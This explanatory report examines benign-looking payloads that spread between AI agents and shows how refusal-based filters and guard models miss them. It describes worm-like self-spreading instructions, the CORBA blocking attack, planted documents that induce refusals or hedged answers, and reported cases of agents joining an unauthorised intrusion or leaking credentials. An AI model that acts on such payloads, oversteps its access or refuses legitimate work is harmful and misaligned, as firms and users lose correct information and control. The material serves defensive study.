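# Benign-looking payloads that spread between AI agents: why refusal-based defences miss them and how the alternatives perform

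## How content spreads between AI agents and what refusal-based defences check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It may read mail, search the web, edit files, run code or place orders, and it usually keeps notes from one task to the next. Firms now run several agents, each with its own job, and let them exchange messages and files, so one agent may act on what another wrote. Hostile or mistaken text that enters through one agent can therefore reach the rest without further effort from the person who wrote it.

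Much of the safety work on language models addresses people asking a model for something dangerous, which is a different problem from content spreading between agents. In refusal-based defences, developers train models to refuse such requests and add filters that block harmful text. These defences have little to detect when the content passing between agents contains no harmful request, as with a polite refusal, a plausible false fact or a link to an ordinary page.

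Most of the evidence on such spread comes from simulations. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) also examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading content but none that spread very successfully. Agents have nonetheless acted together at scale outside any planned experiment. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) recount reports that roughly 1,200 agents, most of them meant to work separately, used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is still unclear how the agents found the board and why so many joined in.

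### One message through six agents

A firm might run six agents, one each for mail, research, purchasing, coding, reporting and scheduling. Each agent has its own memory file, and all six can message one another and read and write a common document store.

A firm receives an email from an outside address. The email falsely states that the maker of a component the firm buys will stop production in the spring, and it names another company that sells a replacement. It contains no request.

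The mail agent reads the email into its context, the text the model receives at each step, which consists of its standing instructions, the current task and whatever its tools have returned. In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) liken the context to short-term memory and distinguish it from the long-term memory that an agent consults in later tasks. The mail agent then files a summary under "suppliers" in the document store and sends a message to the purchasing agent, which writes a line about the discontinued component into its memory.

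A week later, a manager asks the purchasing agent for a reorder plan. The message is no longer in the agent's context, but it is still in its memory, so the agent puts the replacement supplier in the plan. The reporting agent reads the plan and repeats the claim in the monthly report. The claim has now made two hops, where a hop is one transmission from an affected agent to a new one. The reporting agent read the claim in an internal document, in the purchasing agent's words, and nothing in the document showed that it came from a stranger.

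*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a route of this kind. In its simulations, each user had a personal assistant with private memory, and the assistants could communicate only through files that their users exchanged. One starting file carried hostile text. Across 36 test workflows of 3 to 12 agents, the text infected at least one assistant in 78 to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and passed along a chain of at least four in 24 to 76% of runs. The attack directed assistants to send each new file to an outside service that reinserted a clean copy of the text, which helped it spread. The figures therefore apply to agents that can reach any outside address and overstate the risk for agents that cannot.

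### The payload and what makes it travel

The payload is the content whose effect the attacker wants in each agent. Separate carrying instructions make it spread, and an agent can keep the payload without them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used one fixed set of carrying instructions for each model and paired it with many payloads, from a harmless preference for a soft drink brand to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants ended up with the payload in memory, but only 71% also kept enough of the carrying instructions to spread it further, often because agents reworded them. A control that removes carrying instructions can therefore stop the spread but leave the damage in place.

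Conversely, when Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideological messages down chains of agents, some messages kept spreading at the same rate after their ideology had faded.

An agent may pass content on because the content contains instructions to do so. Morris II, the laboratory worm described in Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, made email assistants repeat their input as output. Prompt Infection, which Wu and colleagues cite as a text-based counterpart, relied on messages that replicate between agents.

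Content can also spread because one agent persuades another. Papadopoulos and colleagues set six agents to work on a coding project in a shared workspace and gave one of them a belief and a drive to spread it, with direct messages as its only tool. Each agent had 30 turns, after which a judge model read its memory file for signs that it had adopted the belief. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a campaign for whale welfare, and even planned a whale-translation project, but resisted a message about AI supremacy. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash took up both. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones, which suggests that a message spreads more easily when it looks harmless. The researchers had refined their messages over many rounds to make them more contagious, so the experiment shows what can spread, but not how often it would spread in ordinary conversation.

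The supplier email contains no instructions or persuasion, so a search for suspicious commands, pressure or flattery would find nothing. The mail agent forwards it because its job is to pass on useful news, and news about a supplier looks useful to a purchasing agent.

Text sometimes spreads without any agent choosing to pass it on. If the firm's software saves every incoming email word for word in the document store, the text reaches later readers regardless of how the mail agent judges it. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish this copying by software from spread through persuasion. The distinction matters in practice because better judgement in the mail agent would not stop the software from copying the text.

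### Jailbreaks, injections and non-jailbreak payloads

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to do something its safety training forbids. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker is typically the user. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

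*SoK* (2026), a systematic study of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so the two categories overlap but neither contains the other. For example, an injection that makes a support bot recommend a competitor breaks the application's rules without bypassing the model's safety training. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that an agent that withstands jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to injections typed in by a user.

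A non-jailbreak payload causes harm without containing any request that the model is trained to refuse. It can arrive by injection, as in an email that instructs the scheduling agent to decline every Friday meeting. The supplier email also carries a non-jailbreak payload, but it is not an injection because it contains no instructions.

Install scripts are a borderline case between jailbreak and non-jailbreak payloads. One of the payloads in *Mind Viruses* had agents run an install script from an unknown repository. Running an installer is routine work for a coding agent, and the message can read the same whether the script is safe or malicious. Some agents opened the script before running it. In one exchange, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined and replied that the message looked like a worm. It makes sense to classify such cases by what the agent has read. If it has read only the message, the request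 is ordinary and the payload counts as non-jailbreak. Once it has opened the script and found malware, the request is for something its training forbids. A filter that scores only the message would miss the malware because it doesn't check the script.

### What refusal training and harm filters look for

Refusal training and the tests of it both start from requests that a model should decline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) begins with a hazardous prompt, checks whether the system gives a violating response, then disguises the prompt and measures how far the system's safety behaviour degrades. This method can't be applied to the supplier email, because the email isn't a disguised version of a hazardous prompt.

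A harm filter is a separate model that scores text for harmfulness and blocks text that scores high. Its training data determine what it can score. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trains its filter on two labels, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether a response is. WildGuard, an openly available filter, was trained on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs across 13 risk categories, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The usual tests also measure how well a filter classifies harmfulness. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports results on five such collections of prompts and four of responses. Neither label covers whether a statement is true or whether its sender has any authority to make it, so a filter that passes the supplier email is correct by the standard of its training.

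Developers have also begun to train models against injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to find weaknesses in other models automatically. It found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and the results feed into training, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports. This training should help when the payload spreads through instructions, but it gives an agent no evident reason to doubt a false claim.

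A model can pursue an openly harmful goal that it would refuse if asked directly. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios and tested each model on three versions of them: a legitimate task, a direct harmful request, and the same harmful goal presented as half-finished work for the model to continue. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the model carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Same goal as inherited work |
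|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The sample is small, with one run per scenario and condition, and the Qwen difference is based on three scenarios whose results did not all go in the same direction. A modified model wrote the half-finished work, so it may not resemble what agents pass to each other in practice. Still, the gap for the other three models is wide enough that an operator should not treat a good refusal score as a measure of how an agent handles work from other agents.

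Where a check runs matters as much as how it was trained. A firm can check what the user types, what the model finally produces, tool calls and their results, and messages between agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a software kit in which input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool checks only on the tools to which a developer has attached them. Suppose the six-agent firm builds its workflow this way, with the mail agent first and the reporting agent last. The input check covers the user's request but not the supplier email, which the mail agent fetches with a tool. Neither the input check nor the output check runs for the purchasing agent, because it is in the middle of the chain. Unless someone has attached a check to the tools that fetch mail, send messages and write files, the false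 claim is not checked until it appears in the finished report.

OpenAI also offers a ready-made package that runs its injection check before and after each tool call, to test whether the call matches the user's intent, and its jailbreak check at the input and output boundaries. This covers more of the route, but filing a supplier summary is a reasonable task for a mail agent, so an intent check has no obvious basis for flagging it.

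### When spread grows and when it dies out

Whether a payload stays with one agent or moves through the network depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of new agents that each affected agent affects. In the simplest model,

R = k × p

where k is the number of new agents that an affected agent meets while it remains affected, and p is the chance of transmission at each meeting. Here a meeting includes any occasion on which one agent reads what another has written. Spread grows when R exceeds 1, which is to say when k exceeds 1/p, the threshold that Papadopoulos and colleagues give. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies the same product to five contacts and success rates of 0.84 and 0.40, which gives values of 4.2 and 2.0.

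If p = 0.25, the threshold is four meetings. If each affected agent meets five others (k = 5), R is 1.25 and the expected number of newly affected agents grows by 25% with each hop. Halving p lowers R to 0.625, and the expected total, counting the first agent, is then 1/(1 − R), or about 2.7 agents. These figures are averages. At p = 0.25 and k = 5, an affected agent still has a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) of passing the payload to nobody, so a single test run in which nothing spreads is weak evidence that a network is safe.

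p can be split into the chance that an affected agent reproduces the payload in what it writes and the chance that a reader then adopts it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read an affected file adopted the payload 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Spread failed more often at the writing stage, where affected assistants reproduced the payload in 69% of new files overall, and about half as often with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6.

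The formula assumes that p is constant, contacts are independent and no agent is affected twice. An operator can anticipate how each assumption fails.

A constant p hides large differences between agents and between documents. In simulations with 30 agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that 53% of affected agents passed the payload to no one, while the 20% that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. The reporting agent is probably the most widely read in the six-agent firm, so an average over all six would understate the danger of a false claim in the monthly report.

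Agents are not independent when they share a model, a prompt or a file. If all six agents run on the same model, a message that convinces one will probably convince the others. A shared file also remains a source of new contacts after its author has moved to other work. In the 30-agent simulations, one file was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after it was created. Operators may also undercount contacts. Wu and colleagues tested a common tool for evaluating coding agents and found that two supposedly separate runs could pass information over a default network connection. Switching off networking for the receiving run removed that connection.

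Small networks run out of new agents to affect. In the firm, k cannot exceed five for the mail agent and shrinks with each hop, so R describes only the early phase of spread. In the 30-agent simulations, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on and fell below 1 as unaffected agents became scarce. However, agents can be affected again after a clean-up. If the firm wipes the purchasing agent's memory but leaves the supplier summary in the document store, the false claim can return the next time the agent opens the file.

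## Testing whether a harm filter can see a payload with no harmful text

The supplier email passes a harm filter because nothing in it is harmful to read. A better filter might seem the obvious remedy, but there is a short argument against it:

1. A harm filter computes its score from the text it receives.
2. The damage from a non-jailbreak payload depends on facts outside that text, such as who sent the message, whether it is true, where its link leads and how often it repeats.
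3. A harmful message and a legitimate one can therefore have the same wording.
4. The filter gives both messages the same score, so it blocks both or passes both.

Step 4 follows from the other three. Given 100 pairs of identically worded messages, with one harmful and one legitimate message in each pair, a filter that flags 30 of the harmful messages also flags their 30 legitimate partners. Its detection rate and its false positive rate (the share of legitimate items it wrongly blocks) are both 30%, and changing the threshold moves both together. But steps 1 to 3 are claims about real filters and real payloads, and each is only partly true.

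### How far the premises hold

Step 1 is true of ordinary filters. Google designed ShieldGemma, for example, to detect sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *TRACE* (2026). But an operator can also give a filter the sender's address, the user's original request or a record of everything the agent has done, and the filter then scores that information along with the message.

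A filter can also recover some facts that the message leaves out. If it reads the whole message log, it can count repetitions. If it is a language model, it could use public facts from its training to reject a claim that Paris is in Spain, but it could not check a claim that a component maker will stop production next spring. The argument is therefore strongest for private and recent facts, which make up much of what a firm's agents send each other.

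An agent can also cause harm without any single message being harmful. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticises output filters for assuming that harm shows up in individual prompts or responses, when agents can cause it through a series of harmless-looking steps. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models (harm filters built on language models) mainly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. Such a check has nothing to flag when an agent fails to send a required warning.

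The claim about identical wording holds for the supplier email, since an honest supplier could have sent the same sentences. It is weaker for payloads that tell the reader to keep repeating them, because few legitimate messages do that.

### CORBA and its three detector tests

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, February 2025) tested detectors on a payload that keeps an agent busy with pointless work and makes it send the same instruction to its neighbours. An agent counts as blocked if, from some point on, it produces only the attack's response. The attack steals nothing and contains no abuse, but it wastes computation and stops the system from doing its job.

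The researchers built groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems. They gave the payload to one randomly chosen agent in each trial and averaged the results over ten trials. The baseline was a cruder looping command from earlier work. The table gives the share of agents blocked in groups of ten.

| Model | AutoGen: CORBA | AutoGen: baseline | Camel: CORBA | Camel: baseline |
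|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that CORBA outperforms the baseline, which is clear for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 at this size. On GPT-3.5-turbo, however, the baseline did slightly better, and in AutoGen groups of five it blocked 74% of agents, compared with 22% for CORBA.

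Every agent in those groups could read a shared chat. CORBA's advantage over the baseline was larger when agents could exchange messages only along fixed links. In a star, where one agent has a link to each of the others, CORBA blocked 92 to 98% of agents, depending on the model, and the baseline blocked 72 to 82%. In a chain, CORBA blocked 78 to 88% and the baseline 43 to 45%. In a randomly linked network, CORBA blocked 67 to 75% and the baseline 32 to 57%. Spread peaked after about four turns in the star and six in the random network. In a separate test with six agents talking freely, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

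Zhou and colleagues then tried three detectors. One used GPT-4o as a safety checker to rate the danger of the attack text from 0 to 1. It flagged the text some of the time, but CORBA evaded it much more often than the baseline did. Another monitored the agents' message records as they worked, rating them on the same scale, and intercepted less than 25% of attacks.

The remaining detector measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

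perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity can expose jailbreaks padded with machine-generated gibberish, because random characters score high, but fluent text scores low whatever its purpose. On Llama-3-8B, CORBA scored 1.95 and ordinary messages 1.93. On Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the two differed by less than 0.003. A threshold strict enough to stop CORBA would probably stop many ordinary messages too. The baseline was easier to spot on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 3.92 against 1.74 for ordinary messages.

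The perplexity result should carry over to other fluent payloads. The checker and monitor results are weaker evidence. Both prompts listed violence and pornography and included a general phrase about safety hazards, but neither mentioned loops, repetition or wasted computation, so a low danger score was a reasonable answer. The models are also old. The checker was a GPT-4o version from August 2024, and the agents in the main tests ran on models from the same period or earlier, so the blocking and detection rates are weak evidence about systems in use now.

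*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, is better suited to this purpose because it can run its detection-based defences with either a warning about the specific attack or a generic safety prompt. Comparing the two would show how much of a monitor's failure comes from its instructions.

A monitor told to look for loops might well catch CORBA, because the payload's wording reveals the loop. Limits on loops and agents that recognise self-spreading instructions both exploit this weakness. CORBA is therefore good evidence that harm filters check for the wrong thing, but not that the payload is undetectable from its text.

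### Current guard models on agent traffic

More recent tests give similar results for guard models not trained on agent traffic. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studied attacks that make agents waste computation while still completing the user's task. Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3 read the full record of each run and flagged fewer than 3% of the runs, although they readily flagged a cruder kind of slowdown attack. A prompt asking the agent's own model to check its behaviour did no better. Perplexity stayed within the range of ordinary tool documentation. The paper argues that the guards missed the attacks because they check for unsafe content, while the harm is economic.

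*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. Qwen3Guard flagged 3.3 to 17.8% of harmful runs and 2.7 to 5.2% of benign conversations. It did worst on attacks designed to blend into an agent's normal work, flagging 3.3% of one agent's harmful runs and 2.7% of that agent's benign conversations, which is barely better than flagging at random. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.8% of benign conversations, but it also flagged only 2.7 to 5.6% of harmful runs.

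One of Ma and colleagues' cases resembles the supplier email. A runbook in the agent's workspace, apparently left by a previous administrator, set out documentation conventions. The user asked the agent to save them to memory, and all eleven agents tested did. Two turns later the user asked for an onboarding document, and every agent put credentials in it. The conventions read like ordinary documentation and did no damage until an agent applied them to a later task.

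These guards also miss much of what their developers built them to catch. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 detected 54.0% of jailbreaks collected in the wild and OpenAI's moderation tool detected 49.2%. The guards score even lower on agent runs. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested a range of models on 500 complete agent runs, half of them unsafe. The false positive rates in the table below are calculated from the precision and recall it reports.

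| Model | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-27B | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 10.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 0% |
| NemoGuard | 41.2% | about 41% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | about 40% |
| AgentDoG (4 billion parameters) | 95.6% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | about 18% |

NemoGuard did no better than chance, which its detection rate alone would not show. *AgentDoG* attributes the weak results to training, because many guards learned from single prompts and short conversations, while these runs averaged nine turns with tool calls. Its own small model, trained on agent runs, did far better, so the records must contain signs of harm that the other guards missed. But a run record includes what the agent did next, which a filter does not yet know when it decides whether to deliver a message.

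There is also reason to be cautious about the high scores. The same process generated AgentDoG's training data and the test runs, though with different tools, and GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped label the runs. *StepGuard* (2026) measured an accuracy of 57.0% for AgentDoG and 56.0% for TS-Guard, another guard for agents, on 100 human-verified runs from another source. Training on agent runs helps, but the gain may not carry over to a new system.

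Injection detectors look for text meant to instruct the agent, whether or not the instruction is harmful. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated agent tasks. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the best detector caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench.

A third set, BIPIA, included injected requests for harmless tasks unrelated to the user's task. These are the study's closest match to a benign-looking payload. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but its training data contained inputs from BIPIA. The next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught no more than 20%. The supplier email should be even harder to detect, because it contains no request.

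### The cost of widening a filter

An operator could respond by making the filter more suspicious. Suppose the firm's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and has a 2% false positive rate gives

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

Only 9 of about 209 alarms, or 4.3%, are real. At three minutes per alarm, a person would need over ten hours to check one day's alarms. If the software blocks flagged messages automatically, it stops about 200 legitimate messages a day.

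The next table keeps the 90% detection rate, generously in most cases, and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 4% |
| 10% | 999 | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2,997 | 0.3% |

Each rate in the table is similar to one measured for a real filter. *GuardrailAgent* found that Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of benign prompts and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.2%. AgentDoG's own model flagged about 10% of safe runs, although a run is a larger unit than a message. Liu found rates from zero to over 90% on benign tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. An operator who tested it only on emails would badly underestimate the disruption.

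False alarms also add up over a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign outputs in AgentDojo, and because one flag stops a task, it would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. It gave its highest score to a plain confirmation that a password had been updated.

A 90% detection rate is also an average over different payloads, not the chance of stopping a given payload at each hop. Most filters give the same text the same score every time, so a payload that spreads in unchanged wording and gets past the filter once will get past it at every later hop. The filter does not lower the reproduction number R for these payloads, whereas a 90% chance of stopping each hop would cut it by a factor of ten.

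### Building a matched test set

An ordinary test set mixes harmful and harmless text, so a filter can score well by recognising alarming words. A matched set pairs messages that differ in one fact, which shows whether the filter responds to that fact. The following pairs could be used for the six-agent firm.

| Fact that differs | Legitimate message | Harmful message with the same wording |
|---|---|---|
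| Truth | The component maker is ending production | The component maker is not ending production |
| Sender | A manager tells the scheduling agent to decline Friday meetings | An outside address sends the same instruction |
| Link destination | The link opens a supplier's price list | The same link opens a page the tester has swapped in |
| Repetition | An agent receives a status request once | The agent receives it for the fortieth time in an hour |

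The legitimate messages should come from the firm's own agents. Liu took the recorded tool calls that solve a task and reran them in a clean copy of the environment, without a language model, so that every output was known to be benign. To make the injected versions, Liu planted published attack strings in the data, reran the calls and labelled any output that changed as injected. Comparing whole outputs was more reliable than searching for the planted string, because AgentDojo reformats long text. Identically worded pairs have no textual difference to compare, so when creating each pair, the tester has to record which fact changed. All of these tests should run in an isolated copy of the system, with payloads whose only effect is to leave a harmless marker.

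*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares matched versions of 24 cases, such as a user's request to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user supplies the account number, in another the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool, and in a third the money goes to someone else. The paper measures how strongly outside content influenced each action, a signal that some recent guardrails use. In all 24 cases, the legitimate lookup made the action look more like an attack, even though the action itself was the same. On average, this harmless change moved the signal more than an unauthorised change such as sending the money to the wrong person. A threshold that raised no false alarms missed most of the unauthorised actions.

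Evidence that outside text shaped an action does not show whether the user approved it. An operator who plans to give a filter more context should therefore run each pair several times, first with the message alone and then with the sender, the user's request and the message log added one at a time. For a filter that follows a written prompt, each run should use both a generic prompt and one that names the type of damage.

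It also makes sense to label separately whether the payload was present and whether the agent acted on it. If an agent reads an injected instruction and ignores it, AgentDoG counts the run as safe, and *AgentDrift* (2026) cites earlier work warning that flagging such runs interrupts legitimate tasks. In a network, though, the next agent to read the instruction may obey it.

For each pair, the tester records whether the filter flagged both messages, neither, only the harmful one or only the legitimate one. The share of pairs in which it flagged only the harmful message, minus the share in which it flagged only the legitimate one, equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The result should be close to zero if the messages in each pair are identically worded and the filter receives only the message. A clearly positive result means that the filter is responding to some other difference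 between the messages, perhaps a date or formatting introduced when the set was built.

The tester should choose the threshold on separate data, because choosing it on the test set overstates the filter's performance. Knowing what the filter was trained on is also useful. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA at a 1% false positive rate but only 2.1% in AgentDojo.

Half the messages in a set of matched pairs are harmful, so the set cannot show how many of a filter's alarms would be real in daily use. Estimating that takes a larger sample of ordinary traffic. If a filter raises no false alarms on n independent legitimate messages, the 95% upper confidence limit on its actual false positive rate is about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages without a false alarm, and more if many of them are alike. Liu's best detector raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs,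 which is consistent with a rate as high as 0.9%, or about 88 false alarms a day in the firm.

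## Refusals as the payload

A refusal does damage when the task is legitimate. Suppose a manager at the six-agent firm asks for a comparison of three suppliers. The research agent searches the document store and finds a planted document that falsely claims one supplier's prices are confidential. The agent declines to give those prices and explains why. The reporting agent receives this explanation instead of the prices and leaves the supplier out, so the manager chooses between the other two.

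A filter for harmful compliance won't block the research agent's reply, because the reply is a refusal. If the filter scores the reply at all, it marks the refusal as a success.

The evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection for the few documents most similar to a question and use a language model to answer from them. The research agent does much the same when it consults the document store.

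### Planted documents that block answers

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one added document, which they call a blocker, could stop a RAG system from answering a chosen question. The attacker could edit the blocker and query the system, but could not see which model the system used or change any other document. The researchers tried to make the system refuse on the grounds that information was missing, that an answer would be unsafe, or that it would be misleading. They tested open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, then larger commercial ones such as GPT-4o. The search step returned the blocker for over 97% of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones. Models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable.

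A year later, *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MutedRAG, an attack that uses a model's guardrails to block answers. It plants text containing an openly harmful request, so the model refuses and the user's question goes unanswered. The researchers tested it on eight models, using only questions that the systems had answered before the attack. With one planted text per question, it blocked 65 to 97% of questions in HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. It blocked 25 to 69% in Natural Questions and 25 to 65% in MS-MARCO, two collections of search queries. A harm filter that scans stored documents could detect the planted text, so it does not strictly count as a non-jailbreak payload.

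In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TabooRAG, an attack that works without the harmful text. They planted documents that make an ordinary question look risky to answer but contain no instructions. They developed each document against one model and then used it on nine models, including the original, without first sending the target system any queries. They drew 200 questions from each of the same three collections, left out any that a model failed to answer before the attack, and averaged the results over five runs. They also reran the earlier attacks, and the table shows the share of Natural Questions queries that each attack blocked. For the last column, Prompt-Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injected instructions, screened new documents before they entered the collection.

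| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker documents | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

The older attacks were much less effective on the newer model, but TabooRAG remained effective. It blocked 46 to 95% of questions across all models and collections. When the search step returned the planted document, GPT-5.2 failed to answer about 93 to 97% of the time. GPT-5.2 itself classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky topic.

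Li and colleagues designed the attack that performed best overall, but it did not lead in every test. Another attack, which explicitly tells the model to refuse, blocked more HotpotQA questions on eight of the nine models. After screening, however, its success rate on HotpotQA fell to 7% or less.

Defences against TabooRAG on GPT-5.2 had uneven results. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the rate on MS-MARCO from 68.5 to 43.8% but had almost no effect on the other two collections. A fake-news classifier helped on those two but not on MS-MARCO. A second model checked whether the retrieved documents supported each refusal. It accepted about 96 to 99% of the refusals because it saw the same documents as the agent, including the planted one, which does support refusing.

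### What an "I don't know" can hide

The prompt in these tests told each model to reply "I don't know" if the documents didn't contain the answer. After an attack, that reply could mean the model had found no answer or was withholding one. To find out which, Li and colleagues reran the questions behind 212 such replies with the same documents, removing only that instruction. The model refused explicitly in 206 cases (97%), and the results were similar in each collection (64 of 65, 90 of 93 and 52 of 54).

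They conclude that most of these replies were protective refusals in the wording the prompt prescribed. The test would be stronger with a comparison group. A model that really lacks an answer must also say something else without the standard phrase, and some of those replies might read as refusals too. Running the same test on "I don't know" replies from before the attack would show how many do.

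When the researchers added every document known to contain the correct answer, TabooRAG still blocked 53 to 78% of Natural Questions queries, depending on the model. This supports their reading, because missing information cannot explain those failures. Operators who log refusals should therefore count "I don't know" replies too.

### Why one document works on many models

Developers train their models to refuse requests in similar risk categories, such as physical harm, social bias and legal liability. A document that makes one model place a question in one of these categories is therefore likely to have the same effect on another. Documents developed only against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked 83% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2.

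The models also tended to fail on the same questions. Li and colleagues compared all nine models on 200 questions and found that agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is modest, but far outside the range produced by 10,000 random reshuffles of the data. For each model, they also ranked the questions by how many of the other developers' models the attack had stopped from answering. When they compared a question the model failed to answer with one it answered, the unanswered question ranked higher 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The words in the question and document predicted the outcome much less well.

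This pattern could arise without safety training if, for instance, some planted documents were more believable than others. All nine models had safety training, so the study has no models without it for comparison. However, in five open models, TabooRAG documents shifted internal activity towards what is seen when models refuse harmful requests, while the earlier attacks caused a much smaller shift in the more capable of the five. Safety training is therefore a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

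Running the six-agent firm's research and purchasing agents on models from different developers therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

### Answers that are fluent but useless

A reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call soft failures, which are fluent, on-topic answers that do not commit to the fact the user needs. Their attack, DEJA, exploits the tendency of safety-trained models to hedge when sources appear to conflict.

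A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Scores from 2.0 to 3.5 counted as soft failures and anything lower as a hard failure, such as an open refusal. The researchers began with 100 questions from each of three collections, including one on financial advice, and kept those the system had answered with a score of at least 4. They added the planted document without displacing any legitimate one, so lost sources could not explain a worse answer.

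On Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the attack produced soft failures in 80 to 98% of cases and hard failures in no more than 15%. In one example, the answer still included the correct place name but mixed it with invented alternatives, and its score fell from 5.0 to 2.8. A check that only searched for the correct name would have passed this answer.

These are old models, and the rates were lower on several newer ones. Attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 41 to 77% of the time. Documents developed against Llama-2-7B caused soft failures in 67% of cases on GPT-4.1 mini, 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

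Zhang and colleagues also ran two standard safety classifiers on the answers, one that detects successful jailbreaks and one that detects refusals. The jailbreak and refusal rates were both effectively zero, so a dashboard built on these classifiers would have shown a system that neither produced harmful content nor refused to work.

### When another agent reads the refusal

All four studies tested single question-answering systems. They show that a planted document can make a model decline to answer or hedge, but none passed the result to a second agent. CORBA stopped agents across a network from working, but it spread because agents followed an instruction to repeat it, not because one agent believed another's refusal. The idea that refusals can spread between agents is therefore an inference from how these systems store and search text.

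In the six-agent firm, the refusal is most likely to spread through the document store. If the research agent files its reply there, the store holds a second document giving a reason not to disclose the supplier's prices, this time from a trusted agent. The reply shares many words with the original question, so a similarity search is likely to return it when the purchasing agent asks the same thing. A refusal can also spread more slowly through memory files, if an agent notes that a topic is off limits and applies the note to later tasks.

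For this to happen, the first agent has to save its refusal and the next has to accept it. The second model approved nearly all the refusals, which suggests that acceptance could be common, but that model could read the planted document. An agent that sees only another agent's brief refusal might be less likely to accept it, or might search elsewhere.

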